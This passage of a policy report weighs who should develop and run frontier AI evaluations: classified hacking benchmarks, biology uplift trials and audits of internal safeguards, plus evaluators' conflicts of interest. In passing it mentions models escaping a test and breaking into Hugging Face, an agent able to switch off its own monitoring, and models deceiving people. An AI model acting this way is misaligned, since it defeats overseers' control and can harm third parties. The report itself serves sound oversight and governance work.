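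Their survey of 11 practitioners is more useful. It suggests that if the risks prove critical, each of four demanding kinds of test, including expert red teaming and studies of human users, could take 10 to 100 person-months per model. A body that ran all four on twelve major models a year would need 40 to 400 full-time staff. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, which is in the middle of the range for a single test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it could do a good deal of this work. The EU's unit of 36 people could do much less without contractors.

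The division of work can also change. Stein and colleagues found that officials in aviation and health care learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and then let private auditors take over some of the work. That is a good reason for governments to run new kinds of test themselves at first, even if they plan to hand them over later.

### Who should develop the tests

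*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of who should create a test. Creating a test includes identifying the danger, writing the tasks and deciding how to score them. The paper's scheme builds on the work of Stein and colleagues, and three people worked on both, so agreement between the two schemes is weaker evidence than it may seem.

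They describe four ways to develop a test:

- A government institute does everything itself. This protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow.
- The institute hires outside experts and works with them. It gains their skills and can still use classified material, at the price of more coordination.
- A government, foundation or company gives a third party money to work independently. This encourages experiments, but the funder has less control over quality.
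- The AI company develops the test. It has the expertise and access, and also a strong interest in a reassuring result.

Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria for choosing among these, but they list only eight. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise required, the need for classified information, the urgency, and whether the developer of the test has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily an outsider can verify that the test works.

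A government applying these criteria would first rule out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, money, clearance or access. Among the rest, it would ask who could develop a good test fastest and who is independent enough. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government would also ask whether a public body would notice a bad test. For example, a company could write network-security questions, because outside experts can check the answer key. It would be riskier to let the company decide which harmless laboratory task stands in for making a weapon, because a poor choice is much harder to spot.

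### A hacking benchmark that uses secret information

Suppose a government wants an automated benchmark of hacking ability that draws on its spies' knowledge of foreign attackers. Under both Stein and colleagues' scheme and Thurnherr and colleagues' scheme, the secret information points to a public body, possibly with cleared contractors. Stein and colleagues would normally give benchmarks to private firms, because they rarely involve sensitive information. Thurnherr and colleagues, in their own cyber example, would fund third parties and perhaps require companies to develop tests too.

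But most of the benchmark doesn't need to be secret. Outside experts could write the ordinary tasks, and a small cleared team could add those based on intelligence. A government institute should run it. The practitioners surveyed by Stein and colleagues thought that automated benchmarking takes one to three people about a week per model, so even a small institute could test every major release.

Taxpayers should pay for the secret tasks, which the government needs for its own defence anyway. Developers could pay a fee for each run, since Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

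Neither scheme specifies who should set the threshold. The intelligence agency can explain what a score means, but an official who answers to the legislature should decide how much risk the public should accept, because that is a political question. This would also reduce the NSA's conflict of interest. Stein and colleagues' scheme also leaves out publication and enforcement. The developer needs its model's score and enough detail to fix its safeguards, and a legislative committee with clearance should see everything. The public should at least learn that the government tested the model and whether it crossed the threshold.

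A pilot in August 2026 suggests that outside testers can keep their tasks secret from the developer without asking for the model's weights. Google DeepMind (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute and three other organisations, including the auditing institute AVERI, tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions inside a protected computing environment. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that only AVERI could decrypt and grade its own run and that Google received a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score.

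This method is promising, but the evaluators still had to trust Google's own systems. A hacking test is also harder to run this way than a list of questions, because the model has to use software tools over many steps. A government should try the method on unclassified tasks first.

### An eight-week biology trial

The schemes agree less about who should run a laboratory trial like Active Site's. By the standards of Stein and colleagues, the possible harm is severe, the risk is uncertain and the claims are costly to check, all of which favour a public body. But the trial uses harmless tasks and needs only ordinary access to a model with its filters off, which favours a private one. Stein and colleagues don't say which consideration should take priority.

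For human uplift studies that use unclassified information, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that outsiders can verify. They assume that such studies are fairly cheap to develop, which is wrong for laboratory trials. The high cost of those trials is a reason to have one or two specialist teams serve the whole industry, so it affects how many third parties are needed more than whether third parties should do the testing.

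An organisation like Active Site should therefore design and run the trial. A government institute should check that the harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones, because this is the one part of the design where secret information could help a lot. The institute could also negotiate access to the models, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, so that the researchers would depend less on companies' goodwill.

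Kalkar and colleagues point to the Health Effects Institute as a funding model. It studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees, independent of these sponsors, oversee and review its research. AI companies and a government could pay for biology trials in the same way. This would be better than a voluntary trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into that trust, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding money.

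Kalkar and colleagues also cite drug regulation, where companies run trials of their own products and pay fees that fund the regulator's review. This model would need to change for AI because developers have different incentives. A drug company has to show that its product works, so a trial too small to find anything hurts the company. An AI developer would be happy for an uplift trial to find nothing, so any trial it runs itself should have to rule out a gain above a stated limit.

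A public body should set that limit before the first participant arrives. The companies and the government should get the results on the same day, and there should be a fixed deadline for publishing a public version. Security reviewers could remove dangerous details but not the main result. Nobody from a company that helped pay for the study should sit on the review board.

Thurnherr and colleagues would give urgent tests to whoever can develop them fastest, but even the fastest team needs eight weeks in the laboratory, so neither scheme solves the problem of time.

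### A review of a company's internal safeguards

Stein and colleagues would leave a review of internal safeguards mostly to private auditors with public oversight, because governance and security audits are well established elsewhere. But *Frontier AI Auditing* describes ordinary security audits as mature and finds checks of AI-specific protections, such as those for model weights, far less developed. Stein and colleagues' first step implies that a company shouldn't choose its own auditor for these less developed checks.

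Thurnherr and colleagues offer less guidance here because their criteria cover access to the model, while a reviewer also needs access to staff, documents and monitoring records. Only the company has all of these, but it also has the most to gain from a favorable report.

A mixed team is probably best. An accounting or law firm can check whether the company followed its procedures, while specialists like those at METR attack the safeguards to see whether they work. A public standard should set the minimum questions, and the reviewers should be free to add others. The company should pay the reviewers but not choose them. Britain's financial regulator can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a bank at the bank's expense.

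California and Illinois have so far each adopted a different half of such a system. A California law of September 2026, SB 813, lets the state approve evaluation organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors. It would make sense for Illinois to use California's list, provided California checks for the skills these audits require.

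A regulator should define which failures are serious enough to require action, such as an internal AI agent that can switch off its own monitoring, because no single score could serve as a threshold here. The Illinois law shows that the company's own framework isn't enough.

Kalkar and colleagues would give the complete report to the company and the oversight body, and publish a statement of the scope, result and limitations. They would also let evaluators conclude that there was not enough evidence, which helps with a problem raised in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. If a company refuses access and the assessor makes a best guess, a company with bad news gains by hiding it. If the assessor gives a low score instead, the company can say that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. A finding of insufficient evidence avoids both problems, but it will only put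 pressure on the company if a regulator treats it as a reason to act.

### Should evaluators campaign for testing?

So far, this division of work gives private evaluators a large role. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that many of them are politically vulnerable because their donors also fund groups that campaign for more evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' income. He also thinks evaluators are under pressure to produce frightening results, since a model that deceives people in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that does so in 50%. Developers can benefit too, because a frightening result also advertises how capable their model is.

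Leicht proposes separating testing from campaigning. Evaluators would become ordinary for-profit firms with less attachment to a cause. Government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business would hire them.

The best reply to Leicht is that an evaluator can have views without being biased, as long as those views don't determine the result. Kalkar and colleagues define neutrality this way, and they recommend planning for bias, as forensic laboratories do. Mission-driven evaluators also have a better record than Leicht's argument would suggest. Active Site took money from a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics and still reported that AI made no significant difference to its study's main outcome. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low.

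Profit also creates conflicts of interest, as it did for the credit-rating agencies. Leicht's plan avoids the agencies' conflict if governments and civil society hire the testing firms, but AI companies have far more money to spend on testing, so the same firms would probably want to work for them too. A testing firm would also profit from laws that require more tests. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting California's SB 1047 and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht says the conflict was eventually remedied but probably reduced political support for the bill.

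Leicht is still right that mission-driven evaluators shouldn't choose the tests. Preregistration makes it harder to hide a dull result, but it can't stop an evaluator from studying only the dangers that worry its donors. If a public body or a separately governed fund chose the questions, a mission-driven evaluator could answer them with little risk of distortion. Evaluators that campaign should also disclose their campaigning in their reports.

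He also warns that each alarming result with no consequence makes the next one easier to ignore. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the related complaint that evaluators' plans assume someone will stop a dangerous model. More testing won't fix this, because someone with authority has to say in advance what will happen after each possible result.

### Developers, private evaluators and governments compared

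Developers still employ most of the people who understand frontier AI safety, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that private evaluators often have limited resources.

Government bodies have more authority, but politics can weaken them quickly. Early in President Trump's second term, a memo on federal staffing seemed to tell agencies to dismiss employees still on probation. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* reports that almost everyone at the institute was on probation. The administration later clarified the memo and the institute survived, but a country that relied on a single public tester could have lost it within weeks.

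| | Developers | Private evaluators | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: Anthropic narrowed its own standard for "significant help" | Mixed: METR disagreed with Anthropic publicly, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians: AISI exposed Mythos 5's behaviour, then lost access to new models at the White House's request |
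| Expertise | Best on the model itself; OpenAI and Anthropic hired outsiders to grade biology work | Deep but narrow: Active Site on laboratory trials, Apollo on deception | Uneven: AISI builds its own cyber tests, while critics doubted that Washington had hired the experts it needed |
| Speed | Fastest: Amazon tested, changed and retested a model before wider release | SecureBio took 18 days; Active Site published six months after its trial | AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, but it paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months |
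| Access | Complete | By invitation: close to an employee's for METR at Anthropic, much narrower for Transluce at OpenAI | By law in the EU, by consent for AISI |
| Security | Keeps secrets in-house, but OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | Little access to state secrets; attackers stole one of METR's keys | Can use classified information, but AISI's tests let models act against real people |
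| Cost | Can afford large trials, but Anthropic's had only eight to ten people per group | Relies on donors or industry: Active Site's $1.9 million trial used both | Relies on public budgets: the US institute's first $10 million would have paid for about five such trials |
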